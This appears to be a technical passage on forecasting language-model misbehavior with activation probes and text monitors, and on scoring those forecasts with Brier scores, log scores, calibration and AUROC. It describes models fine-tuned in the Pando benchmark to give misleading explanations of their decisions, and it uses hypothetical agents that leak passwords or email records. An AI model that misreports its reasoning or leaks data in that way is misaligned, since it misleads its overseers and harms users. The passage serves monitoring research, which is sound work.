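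Trained forecasters can do poorly on unfamiliar material. One trained on factual claims and math problems had a correlation of 0.005 when forecasting repeated answers on logic puzzles, which rose to 0.438 after at most 600 further training steps on the puzzles. Trained forecasters also don't always outperform untrained readers. When Levy and colleagues tested predictions of whether OLMo's answer had depended on a hint in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6, an untrained reader, scored 0.768, while a forecaster trained directly on the task scored 0.732. A forecaster that had first learned to predict the effect of deletions scored 0.800. Including both a trained forecaster and an untrained reader is safest because it's hard to guess which will be stronger.

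### Rerunning the model

The most direct way to learn how a model will respond to a prompt is to run it on that prompt. If the model misbehaves with probability p, and a forecaster uses the frequency observed in n earlier runs, the expected squared error of the forecast for the next run is

p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)/n.

The first term comes from the randomness of the next run, which can't be removed in advance. The second comes from having only n runs to estimate p. A white-box forecast made before the answer begins can therefore remove at most 1/(n + 1) of the baseline's error, even if it predicts p exactly. That is half the error if the baseline used one earlier run, 9% if it used ten, and only 3% if it used thirty.

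The limit doesn't apply once the run has started. Activations partway through an answer reflect the random choices the model has made so far, which reruns from the original prompt can't reveal. A fair rerun baseline would restart the model from the same point, as Chan and colleagues did when they cut the reasoning after each sentence.

A forecast that doesn't beat reruns can still be useful, because reruns are often impractical. Ten reruns of a model that reasons at length multiply the bill by about ten and delay the reply, whereas a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of a single run. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each math problem to the model with the best balance of expected accuracy and price. On one benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at 70% lower cost. Trying every model on every problem first would have cost more than the routing saved.

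Rerunning the agent is also a weak baseline when the misbehavior is rare. If an agent leaks a password in one run out of 10,000, ten reruns will almost always show no leaks, and it would take about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A probe might detect that one prompt is much riskier than another even when neither produces a leak in the reruns.

Some actions can't be repeated. Once an agent has emailed a customer's records to a stranger, running it again doesn't undo the disclosure. A company could test the agent in a simulation first, but the simulation may be inaccurate, and the model may detect it. Conversations with people are similar, because nobody can know what the user would have typed if the model had replied differently.

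Researchers can still use reruns in the laboratory to show how much of the variation in a model's behavior is predictable. The baseline for judging an interpretability tool's practical value is the best forecast its user could otherwise get in time.

### Answer probabilities

At every step, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token. Some interfaces return the probabilities of the most likely tokens and others return none, so whether these probabilities count as black-box information depends on the interface.

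The model's output probabilities are a very strong baseline when the behavior depends on a single token. If a model must reply "yes" or "no", one forward pass gives the probability of each reply, which would otherwise take hundreds of reruns to estimate. A probe on the last layer that predicts the same reply may do little more than recompute this probability, since the model calculates it from those activations.

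Answer probabilities are much less useful when the answer follows a long chain of reasoning. Levy and colleagues tested how well the probability each model assigned to its final answer predicted whether another run would give the same answer. The correlation was 0.129 for OLMo and 0.206 for Qwen3.5-2B, far below the correlations for their trained forecasters. Presumably the reasoning has mostly settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so the probability can be high even if another run would reach a different answer.

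The choice of baseline depends on the decision it will inform. Anyone who can read a model's activations can also get its answer probabilities, so a company deciding whether to build probes should include those probabilities in the baseline. A regulator deciding whether outside auditors need access to activations should leave the probabilities out if the auditors can't currently see them. The regulator might also run a second comparison with the probabilities included, to find out whether releasing them would be enough.

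### Matching the budgets

A white-box forecaster can also outperform a black-box baseline because it had more training data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 5,000 labeled transcripts and compares it with a language model that got only a paragraph of instructions. The language model lacks both the activations and the 5,000 labels. To find out which matters, the researcher should train a text classifier on the same labeled transcripts or fine-tune the language model on them. The gap between Behavior Forecasters and untrained readers has the same ambiguity, which Levy and colleagues acknowledge by calling GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 "naive readers".

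Both investigators should get the same number of queries. If one runs the model on 50 extra prompts to collect activations, the black-box investigator should get 50 extra prompts too. Labels that depend on rerunning the model can quickly use up a query budget. With ten runs of the original prompt and ten of each version with one part removed, a prompt with eight removable parts takes 90 runs to label, so 9,000 runs cover only 100 such prompts.

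A probe usually needs less compute than a black-box baseline. A language model that reads every transcript may cost as much to run as the model it monitors, and a company with a billion conversations to check might not be able to afford it. The probe should then be compared with a baseline the company can afford, such as a small fine-tuned classifier. The expensive model's score is still worth reporting, because language models get cheaper to run.

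### Pando

In *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues built a benchmark that gives every forecaster the same examples and controls how much the model reveals about itself. They fine-tuned the small open model Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each rule is a decision tree, a flowchart in which every answer leads to another question or to a decision. The model reads a description with ten facts, and the rule depends on one to four of them. In a scenario about policy violations, for example, the model might answer yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70, regardless of the user's trust score and the other facts.

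The experiment used three scenarios (the other two were about buying a car and choosing a film), four sizes of tree and three explanation conditions, with 20 models for each combination, or 720 in total. In the faithful condition, the researchers trained each model to explain its decisions by citing its real rule. In the misleading condition, they trained it to cite a different rule that used none of the same facts. For example, a model might follow the rule about oversight, logging and risk but cite an unauthorized user with a complex request as its reason for objecting. The remaining models got no training in explanation.

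Each forecaster saw a model's decisions on ten randomly chosen descriptions and had to predict its decisions on 90 others. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule based on the ten examples, and GPT-4.1 applied it to the new cases. Some forecasters also got the output of one interpretability tool on the same ten examples. One black-box forecaster got the model's explanations instead, which the researchers obtained by starting the model's reply with its decision and the word "because" and letting the model continue.

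The explanation conditions address a problem that Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. If a model would state its rule when asked, an investigator who recovers the rule with a white-box tool may credit the tool, although a simple question would have worked. The researchers prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. Write A(D, V) for the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the examples and the explanation, and A(D, V, W) for the highest with the tool's output as well. Then

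0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(I/2),

where I is the information that W provides about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

The left side holds because a predictor can always ignore the tool. For the right side, let η be the probability of a "yes" given everything the predictor knows. The best guess is correct with probability ½ + |η − ½|, so the tool can raise accuracy by at most the average amount it changes η. Pinsker's inequality bounds this average change by √(I/2).

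If the tool only repeats what the examples and the explanation already contain, I is zero and so is the possible gain. Otherwise the bound is loose. At 0.005 nats it allows a gain of five percentage points, and above 0.5 nats it exceeds 50 points and no longer rules out any gain. The bound also applies to ideal predictors. A real one may miss patterns in the ten examples, and a tool could help it notice them without adding any information.

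The table gives the percentage of new cases that each forecaster predicted correctly. The 90% confidence intervals are about two points either way.

| Information used | No explanation training | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
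| Examples and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Examples and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Examples and a vote of decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

The best tool was relevance patching, which traces a decision back through the network to estimate how much each fact contributed. Without explanation training, it raised accuracy from 75.0% to 79.7%. Plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact, helped somewhat less. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

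To find out why, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that the tools gave each fact. Whether a fact was part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, after accounting for which fact it was and its value, compared with about 2% or less for sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders' features mostly failed to distinguish the facts that mattered to the decision from the ones that didn't. They also had the coding agent Claude Code spend about 25 hours on 78 attempts to build a better forecaster. The agent improved on relevance patching by one or two points and found no new source of information.

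When the model's explanations were faithful, asking the model scored 81.8%, against 79.4% for relevance patching, the best tool. Asking can therefore beat the best tool, but the tool might still improve predictions when combined with the explanations. This wasn't tested, because the forecasters with tools never saw the explanations. Testing it would require giving the same forecaster both.

When the explanations were misleading, they reduced accuracy to 73.1%, while relevance patching still reached 78.7%. A vote of decision trees reached 78.5% without a language model or access to the model's internals. This method searches for decision trees that fit the ten examples and lets them vote on each new case. It assumes that the hidden rule is a decision tree, an advantage that no auditor of a real model would have. Even so, its score shows that the ten examples contained information that GPT-5.1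 had missed. In the condition without explanation training, the same vote accounts for almost half of relevance patching's lead over the examples alone.

The measured gain depends heavily on the baseline and the number of examples. On two of the three scenarios, without explanation training, relevance patching scored 78.8%. A logistic regression on the ten examples scored 63.5%, and GPT-5.1 with the same examples scored 74.0%, so the gain is about 15 points over the regression but only about 5 over GPT-5.1. When Zhong and colleagues cut the number of examples from ten to three, relevance patching's lead over the examples alone rose to about 10 points, both with misleading explanations and without explanation training. The lead shrank as they added examples.

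## Scoring probability forecasts and computing skill

Zhong and colleagues graded Pando's forecasters on the percentage of decisions they predicted correctly. This is a poor measure for rare misbehavior because, as Gilbert pointed out in 1884, a forecaster can score well by always predicting that a rare event won't happen. It also treats a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%. Better scores take into account the probability the forecaster gave.

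Suppose a company has 1,000 transcripts, in 100 of which the model's final answer contains misbehavior. Three forecasters see each transcript up to the start of that answer:

- The base-rate forecast is 0.10 every time.
- The text monitor, a language model that reads the transcript, gives 0.30 to 200 transcripts, 60 of which end in misbehavior. It gives 0.05 to the other 800, 40 of which do.
- The combined forecast uses the text monitor and a probe. The probe splits the 200 suspicious transcripts in half. The combined forecast is 0.55 for one half, where 55 out of 100 end in misbehavior. It is 0.05 for the remaining 900 transcripts, 45 of which do.

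If a forecast above 50% counted as "yes", the text monitor would never predict misbehavior and would be right 90% of the time. The combined forecast would be right 91% of the time, so accuracy would hide most of what the probe contributed.

### The Brier score

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that weather forecasters couldn't improve by "playing the system". The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

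B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast for case i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so the scores in the 1950 paper are twice as large.) The text monitor's score is

(60 × 0.70² + 140 × 0.30² + 40 × 0.95² + 760 × 0.05²) / 1,000 = 0.080.

The base-rate forecast scores 0.090 and the combined forecast scores 0.0675.

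It takes one line of algebra to show that honesty is the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of misbehavior is q but states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the term (p − q)², which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Someone who believes the probability is 0.30 expects a score of 0.21 for stating 0.30, 0.25 for stating 0.50, and 0.30 for stating 0.

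A score is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected result, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. Some natural-looking scores are not proper. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, give the example of the mean absolute difference between forecasts and outcomes, where lower is better. If p is the stated probability and q is the believed one, the expected score is q + p(1 − 2q), so anyone who thinks the event is less likely than not does best by stating 0. On the 1,000 transcripts, the useless forecast of always stating 0 would score 0.10, better than the combined forecast at 0.135 and the text monitor at 0.16.

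The choice of score also matters for a probe, even though a probe has no beliefs to misreport. Wheatcroft (2019) points out in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* that tuning a model's parameters on an improper score leads to the wrong values.

Forecasters at the US Weather Bureau tried Brier's score on six-hour rain forecasts for several months. Some complained at first, and Brier thought this was mostly because they misunderstood the method or were disillusioned to find how rarely they could predict rain with confidence. He warned that a forecaster who tries to beat the score with unjustified probabilities of 0 or 1 is "fooling nobody but himself". According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), proper scores became a standard way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology during the 1970s.

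### Skill and incremental skill

A Brier score of 0.0675 means little on its own. If only 2% of the transcripts ended in misbehavior, a constant forecast of 2% would score 0.0196 without telling anyone which transcripts to worry about. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain that scores are directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same cases. The skill score compares a forecast with a reference on those cases:

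SS = 1 − S/S_ref

S is the forecast's score and S_ref is the reference's. This version assumes a perfect forecast scores 0. With the base rate as the reference, the text monitor's skill is 1 − 0.080/0.090 = 0.11, and the combined forecast's is 1 − 0.0675/0.090 = 0.25. Incremental skill uses the text monitor as the reference, so the combined forecast's incremental skill is 1 − 0.0675/0.080 = 0.16.

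A paper that reported only the 0.25 would make the probe look better than it is, since the text monitor alone achieves 44% of that reduction in error. The incremental skill is the difference between the two skill scores divided by the share of the error that the text monitor leaves: (0.25 − 0.11)/(1 − 0.11) = 0.16. The same formula works for any paper that reports both skill scores over the same base rate.

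The same issue arises in meteorology. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives the example of forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period with a clear trend. Their skill is about 36% when measured against the long-run distribution of temperatures, but drops to 23% against a simple forecast based on the previous summer's temperature.

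### Murphy's partition

A forecaster can get a bad Brier score by failing to tell risky cases from safe ones, or by telling them apart and attaching the wrong numbers. In 1973 Murphy found a way to separate these faults. Group the cases by forecast, so that n_k of the N cases have the forecast p_k, and the event happens in a share o_k of them. If ō is the share of all cases in which it happens, then

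B = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. The second is the resolution, which grows as the groups' event frequencies move away from the base rate. The last term, the uncertainty, depends only on the outcomes, so no forecaster can change it.

Murphy's proof was long, but Siegert gives a much shorter one. Replace every forecast with the event frequency in its group and call the new score B_recal. Let B_base be the score of a constant forecast of ō. Then it is trivially true that

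B = (B − B_recal) − (B_base − B_recal) + B_base,

and the three terms turn out to be Murphy's. Calibration error is therefore what a forecaster loses by attaching the wrong numbers to the groups, and resolution is how far the groups would beat the base rate with the right ones.

All three forecasts in the example are perfectly calibrated, so they differ only in resolution. Now suppose that the combined forecast sorts the transcripts into the same two groups, but its probabilities are 0.95 and 0.01 instead of 0.55 and 0.05:

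| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Incremental skill | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0800 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Combined | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Combined, overconfident | 0.0174 | 0.0225 | 0.0849 | −0.06 | 0.75 |

The uncertainty is 0.09 in every row. The overconfident forecast separates the transcripts exactly as well as before, but its probabilities are worse than the text monitor's. Over 90% of its calibration error comes from the 100 transcripts with a forecast of 0.95, because 45 of them end without misbehavior.

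A probe with negative incremental skill may still be useful. Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but can't improve resolution. Here, changing 0.95 back to 0.55 and 0.01 back to 0.05 would restore the full gain.

Every proper score has a similar partition. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves this and shows that better-informed forecasts have higher resolution. A forecaster with the text and the activations is at least as well informed as one with the text alone. If the first forecaster has lower resolution on a large test, it is probably using the activations badly, perhaps because it learned accidental patterns in its training data.

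Real probes rarely produce the same forecast twice, which complicates the partition. If all 1,000 forecasts were different, every group would contain one transcript, its event frequency would be 0 or 1, and any forecaster would appear to have the maximum resolution of 0.09. Researchers usually sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10%. Because forecasts vary within each bin, Murphy's three terms then don't quite add up to the Brier score, though the terms in Siegert's version do. Even so, *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that a partition computed from a sample makes the score achievable by recalibration look better than it is.

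### What AUROC leaves out

Studies of probes often report AUROC, which depends only on how a forecaster ranks the cases. The combined forecast ranks a random transcript with misbehavior above a random one without it 0.55 × 0.95 ≈ 52% of the time. The two tie 45.5% of the time, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.75. Changing the forecast probabilities from 0.55 and 0.05 to 0.95 and 0.01 preserves the ranking and therefore the AUROC, but makes the incremental skill negative.

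Because AUROC depends only on how forecasts are ranked, a researcher can compare a probe's raw output with a language model's suspicion rating from 1 to 10 without turning either into a probability. AUROC also doesn't depend on the base rate. If the researcher balanced the test by randomly discarding 800 of the 900 transcripts without misbehavior, the combined forecast's AUROC would stay at about 0.75. But its probabilities would be badly off, because about 92% of the transcripts with a forecast of 0.55 would now end in misbehavior. The WMO guide describes AUROC as a measure of potential usefulness, meaning how useful a forecast might be once someone has fixed its calibration.

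Even among perfectly calibrated forecasts, the one with the highest AUROC may not be the best, and AUROC can't show which users a forecast will suit. Suppose a screening monitor gives 0 to 500 transcripts, none of which end in misbehavior, and 0.20 to another 500, 100 of which do. Its AUROC is 0.78, higher than the combined forecast's 0.75, but its Brier score is 0.080, no better than the text monitor's. An investigator with time to read 100 transcripts would find 55 cases of misbehavior with the combined forecast and about 20 with the screening monitor. A company that wanted to leave half its transcripts unread would prefer the screening monitor, because it would miss no cases, while the combined forecast would miss about 25.

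*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) shows that AUROC need not be proper, so a forecaster who maximizes it has no particular reason to state true probabilities. A high AUROC can also hide overconfidence, such as Brier found in 85 rain forecasts. Rain was more common after higher forecasts, but it followed only half of the forecasts of 80% or more.

Comparing the AUROCs of a probe and a text monitor doesn't show whether using both would help. That depends on whether the probe catches different cases from the monitor, which it can do even with a lower AUROC and may rarely do even with a higher one. To find out, researchers need to score a forecast that combines the two.

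### Measuring information in bits

The logarithmic score, or log score, is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecast is 0.30, the penalty is 1.74 when misbehavior occurs and 0.51 when it doesn't. This score is also strictly proper, because its expected value, −q log₂ p − (1 − q) log₂(1 − p), is lowest only at p = q.

The unit is the bit, and JWGFVR's *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. “ignorance”*, a page by a working group on forecast verification, explains why with a story about two people. Alice is shut in a room and Bob is outside, sending messages about the weather. If they both have a good forecast, they can agree on a code with short messages for likely weather and long ones for unlikely weather. Now suppose Bob has to tell Alice which of the 1,000 transcripts ended in misbehavior. With an efficient code, he needs about:

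- 469 bits if they both have only the base rate;
- 405 bits if they have the text monitor's forecasts;
- 357 bits if they have the combined forecasts;
- 510 bits if they rely on the overconfident forecasts.

The probe saves 48 bits, or 0.048 bits per transcript, which is the information it adds beyond the text monitor. If both forecasters used their available information optimally, the expected saving would equal the quantity I in Pando's bound.

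A gain in bits can also be expressed as a betting return. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory* (Roulston and Smith, 2002) relates the log score to the returns from betting in proportion to the forecast probabilities. If a bookmaker set fair odds using the text monitor, a gambler who divided each stake according to the combined forecast would double their money about once every 21 transcripts.

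The overconfident forecast beats the base rate on the Brier score (0.0849 against 0.090) but loses to it on the log score (510 bits against 469). Proper scores can disagree like this because properness guarantees that the true probabilities score best but doesn't determine how other forecasts rank.

Both scores add up the losses of many imagined users, each of whom acts when the forecast passes a certain threshold. A user who acts at 1% cares much more about missed misbehavior than about false alarms, and a user who acts at 99% has the opposite priorities. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score puts far more weight on those near 0 and 1. The screening monitor therefore ties with the text monitor on the Brier score but has a better log score (361 bits, compared with 405), because its zeros greatly help users who would act on a small risk.

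The log score is therefore the better choice when the difference between a risk of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 matters, as it often does for dangerous and very rare events. It is also a natural way to measure how much information activations provide beyond the text. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including it because it can be interpreted directly in terms of probabilities and information.

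The drawback of log loss is that a single mistake can dominate the result. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, note that the loss becomes infinite if something happens after a forecast of 0. With imperfect labels, that one case might be a labeling error. A researcher can set a minimum forecast of, say, 0.001 before the test, but a mistake at that minimum still adds about 10 bits to the loss, a fifth of the total reduction from using the probe on all 1,000 transcripts. The Brier score is safer when the labels are noisy because it can't exceed 1 for any case.

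### The limits of skill scores

The meaning of a skill score of zero depends on the reference forecast. Constant forecasts of 0.50 and 0.10 are equally uninformative, but in the example their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.090. With 0.50 as the reference, even the overconfident forecast has a skill of 0.66. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that this problem is unavoidable for any proper score that averages a penalty over cases. If every constant forecast received the same expected score, the score could not favor the true probability, as a proper score must. They suggest requiring a forecast to beat the best unskilled forecast.

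Skill scores are also unstable in small samples. Suppose a test has only 20 transcripts, the combined forecast is 0.55 for two and 0.05 for the other 18, and just one transcript ends in misbehavior. The skill over the sample's base rate is 0.42 if that transcript is one of the two and −0.63 if it is one of the 18. With a true base rate of 10%, about 12% of such tests would contain no misbehavior, and skill would be undefined because the reference forecast would have zero error.

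Skill scores are also biased. Wheatcroft considers two equally good forecasters whose errors follow the same normal distribution, scored by mean squared error. The skill of one relative to the other should be zero, but its expected value over N cases is −2/(N − 2), which is −0.11 for 20 cases and −0.002 for 1,000. Wheatcroft's simulations also found bias in the skill versions of the Brier and log scores, but not in the plain difference between two scores.

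Another problem is that the Brier skill score is no longer proper when the reference is the base rate of the test sample itself, because the outcomes then affect the reference's error as well as the forecaster's. In a sample with little misbehavior, the reference's error is small, so the forecaster's errors count for more. Forecasters can therefore raise their expected skill by stating probabilities slightly lower than they believe. Someone who believes that each of 20 transcripts has an independent 10% chance of misbehavior maximizes expected skill by stating about 8.9% (leaving out samples where the skill is undefined). With 1,000 transcripts the best forecast is 9.9%, in line with Murphy's finding that the benefit of dishonesty becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

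Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that taking the base rate from other data makes the skill score proper again. This doesn't help with incremental skill, because the text monitor's error always depends on the outcomes in the test. The simplest remedy is to train and grade forecasters on the raw Brier score and compute skill only when reporting the results.

The top of the scale can be misleading too. A skill of 1 requires knowing every outcome in advance, which Wheatcroft argues is often impossible. A weather forecaster with a perfect model of the atmosphere would still be uncertain because the model's input observations are imprecise. Wheatcroft would rather measure progress toward the best possible probability forecast, but notes that nobody ever knows that forecast's score.

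For language models, researchers can estimate that score by rerunning the model from the point where the forecast was due. The score is the average of p(1 − p), where p is each transcript's rate of misbehavior. Estimates of p(1 − p) from n reruns are too low on average, which multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects. Suppose the average over the 1,000 transcripts is 0.060. Then no forecast made at that point can be expected to have an incremental skill above 1 − 0.060/0.080 = 0.25. The combined forecast, with a skill of 0.16, has removed five eighths of the error that a forecast made then could be expected to remove.

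Wheatcroft's last criticism is that skill scores are hard to interpret. People can picture a 25% cut in the average distance between forecast and outcome, but not a 25% cut in the average squared distance. For the log score, a percentage leaves out the informative part, the number of bits. Skill scores based on different measures also aren't comparable. The combined forecast's incremental skill is 0.16 on the Brier score and 0.12 on the log score, although the forecasts and outcomes are the same.

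Wheatcroft recommends reporting plain differences between scores. The combined forecast's Brier score is 0.0125 lower than the text monitor's, with a 95% interval of about 0.007 to 0.018. If the test had only 100 transcripts with the same proportions, the interval would run from −0.005 to 0.030, and we couldn't be confident that the probe had helped. Plain differences are hard to compare between tests with different base rates, so skill scores are still worth reporting. But a paper should also give the raw scores of the forecast and the reference, because readers can compute the skill from those but not the other way round.

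## Checking calibration and setting an alarm threshold

The overconfident version of the combined forecast ranked the 1,000 transcripts well, but its probabilities were wrong. Raw probe scores often have the same problem. The usual fix is recalibration, which uses cases with known outcomes to fit a rule that converts raw scores into probabilities. If the resulting probabilities are reliable, a company can use them to work out which transcripts are worth paying someone to review.

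### Turning scores into probabilities

Meteorologists have been correcting weather-model output in this way since 1968, when the US weather service issued its first forecasts from "model output statistics". Weather models only approximate what happens near the ground, so their output has systematic errors. Meteorologists pair past output with the weather that followed, fit a regression and apply it to new output. The regression corrects these errors and can also forecast things the model doesn't compute, such as visibility at an airport. A probe is the same kind of regression, but its inputs are activations instead of weather-model output.

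The regression depends on the weather model staying the same. Meteorologists traditionally needed at least two years of output from a nearly unchanged model, and an upgrade usually made the corrections worse. To get data for a new model sooner, they run it on past weather. Anyone who uses a probe has the same problem whenever the developer updates the language model. They can run the new version on old prompts, but they have to label its answers again.

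Logistic scaling, or Platt scaling, fits two numbers, k and m:

p = σ(k·s + m)

Here s is the raw score and σ is the same function as in a probe. If the forecaster already gives probabilities, s should be their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The overconfident forecasts of 0.95 and 0.01 have log-odds of 2.94 and −4.60. With k = 0.42 and m = −1.03, they become 0.55 and 0.05. A k below 1 reduces overconfidence by shrinking the differences between log-odds. Any positive k leaves the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged.

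Silva Filho and colleagues show that a logistic curve fitted to the probabilities themselves suits underconfident forecasts but fits overconfident ones badly, and that it miscalibrates forecasts that were already calibrated. Fitting the curve to the log-odds avoids this last problem, because k = 1 and m = 0 leave a forecast unchanged.

Fitting two numbers doesn't take much data. *LProp* (2026), which estimates the risk that an AI agent will fail at a question-answering task, used 103 to 123 development cases for each setting and froze the numbers before the test.

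Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm fits it by grouping neighboring values wherever one is higher than the next, replacing each group with its average, and repeating until no value is followed by a lower one. For example, suppose six transcripts, sorted from the lowest score to the highest, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second value is higher than the third, so both become 0.5. That is still higher than the fourth, so all three become 1/3, and the result is 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1. A new transcript gets the fitted probability for its score.

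This method can fit any rising curve, but it easily overfits. In the example, a single honest transcript at the bottom is enough to produce a forecast of 0, which can make the log loss infinite.

The standard summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher groups the forecasts into bins, takes the gap between the average forecast and the event frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. For the overconfident forecast, the ECE is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.076. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used ECE to evaluate probes that judge whether medical statements are correct. Across 16 combinations of language model and writing style, the raw probe outputs had a mean ECE of 0.341, although the probes ranked the statements well. Platt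 scaling reduced the mean to 0.135. Isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted. After Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations still had an ECE above 0.05, the conventional limit for good calibration.

Researchers should therefore divide their cases into three sets: one to train the probe, one to fit the recalibration and one to test the result. The probe's scores on its own training cases are too confident because it was fitted to them. The recalibration cases can't be used for testing either. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression always has zero calibration error on the data used to fit it, so zero error on those cases doesn't show that the scores are calibrated on new ones.

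Another option is to train the probe to be calibrated. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained linear probes, with the Brier score as the loss, to estimate whether a language model's verdicts were right. A probe with thousands of weights can still overfit, so its calibration needs checking on new cases too.

### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the forecast probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. Points for a calibrated forecast lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the probabilities were too high, and points above it mean they were too low. The overconfident forecast has one point well below the diagonal, at (0.95, 0.55), and one slightly above it, at (0.01, 0.05). The WMO guide adds that a flatter curve means less resolution. Recalibration moves each point horizontally because it changes the forecasts but not the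 outcomes.

Points based on few cases can be misleading. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920, in which rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%. The difference could easily be due to chance, because if the true probability of rain was 45%, the standard error for 15 forecasts is about 13 percentage points.

Wider bins contain more cases but hide differences within each bin. *NEXUS* (2026), which presents a safety system for AI agents that use tools, includes a reliability diagram that spreads 128 test cases over 15 bins, an average of fewer than nine per bin. The paper treats the diagram as a rough guide and relies on the ECE and the Brier score. Platt scaling cut the ECE of the system's risk scorer from 0.085 to 0.013, but the ECE also depends on the bins.

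A small change in the number of bins can change a reliability diagram substantially. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted the same 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three diagrams look drastically different. A researcher who tried all three could choose the most flattering one.

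Their alternative, CORP, uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm to set the bins, so nobody has to choose their number or edges. In the six-transcript example, the three transcripts that ended up at 1/3 form one bin. The diagram plots each bin's value, such as this 1/3, against the original forecasts. One set of rain forecasts for Niamey, from Europe's main weather center, was clearly too high. The algorithm pooled the forecasts between 17% and 38%, and it rained after only 12.5% of them. It also pooled those between 40% and 81%, and it rained after 48.1% of them.

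CORP also includes a test of whether noise could explain the curve's distance from the diagonal. Dimitriadis and colleagues simulate outcomes as if every forecast probability were correct, redraw the curve many times, and shade a band around the diagonal that contains 90% of the results. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that if the real curve leaves the band, noise alone is unlikely to be the cause. The simulation assumes that the cases are independent, so the band will usually be too narrow if a test contains, for example, ten attempts at each of 50 tasks.

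A forecast can have a good reliability diagram without being useful. If a forecaster gives every transcript the base rate as its probability of misbehavior, the diagram has a single point on the diagonal and the ECE is zero. Papers should therefore report the Brier score alongside the ECE, since it also depends on how well the forecasts separate transcripts with misbehavior from those without.

### Probes compared with stated confidence

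In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes are better calibrated than the probabilities a model states. They asked language models to answer questions about future news events and give the probability that each answer was correct. They also trained probes on the models' activations to estimate the same probability. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained for forecasting. The other two were general-purpose models, used unchanged.

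| Model | ECE, probe | ECE, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The Eternis model was overconfident when it assigned high probabilities. Answers it gave about a 93% chance of being right were right 70% of the time, and those it gave 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe's probabilities stayed close to its actual accuracy throughout. Its advantage shrank on questions from other sources. On sports news, the probe's ECE was 0.064 and the Eternis model's was 0.089. On questions from Al Jazeera, they were 0.140 and 0.178.

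This is good evidence that probes can supply calibrated forecasts, but weaker evidence that the activations contain information missing from the stated probabilities. The probes were trained on thousands of labeled answers, while the stated probabilities were not corrected. For the Eternis model, the probe and the stated probabilities ranked answers equally well, so Platt scaling of the stated probabilities might have closed much of the gap. Sarfati and colleagues also seem to have chosen the Eternis probe's type and layer using the test questions, which would slightly inflate its results. They used separate validation questions for the GLM models.

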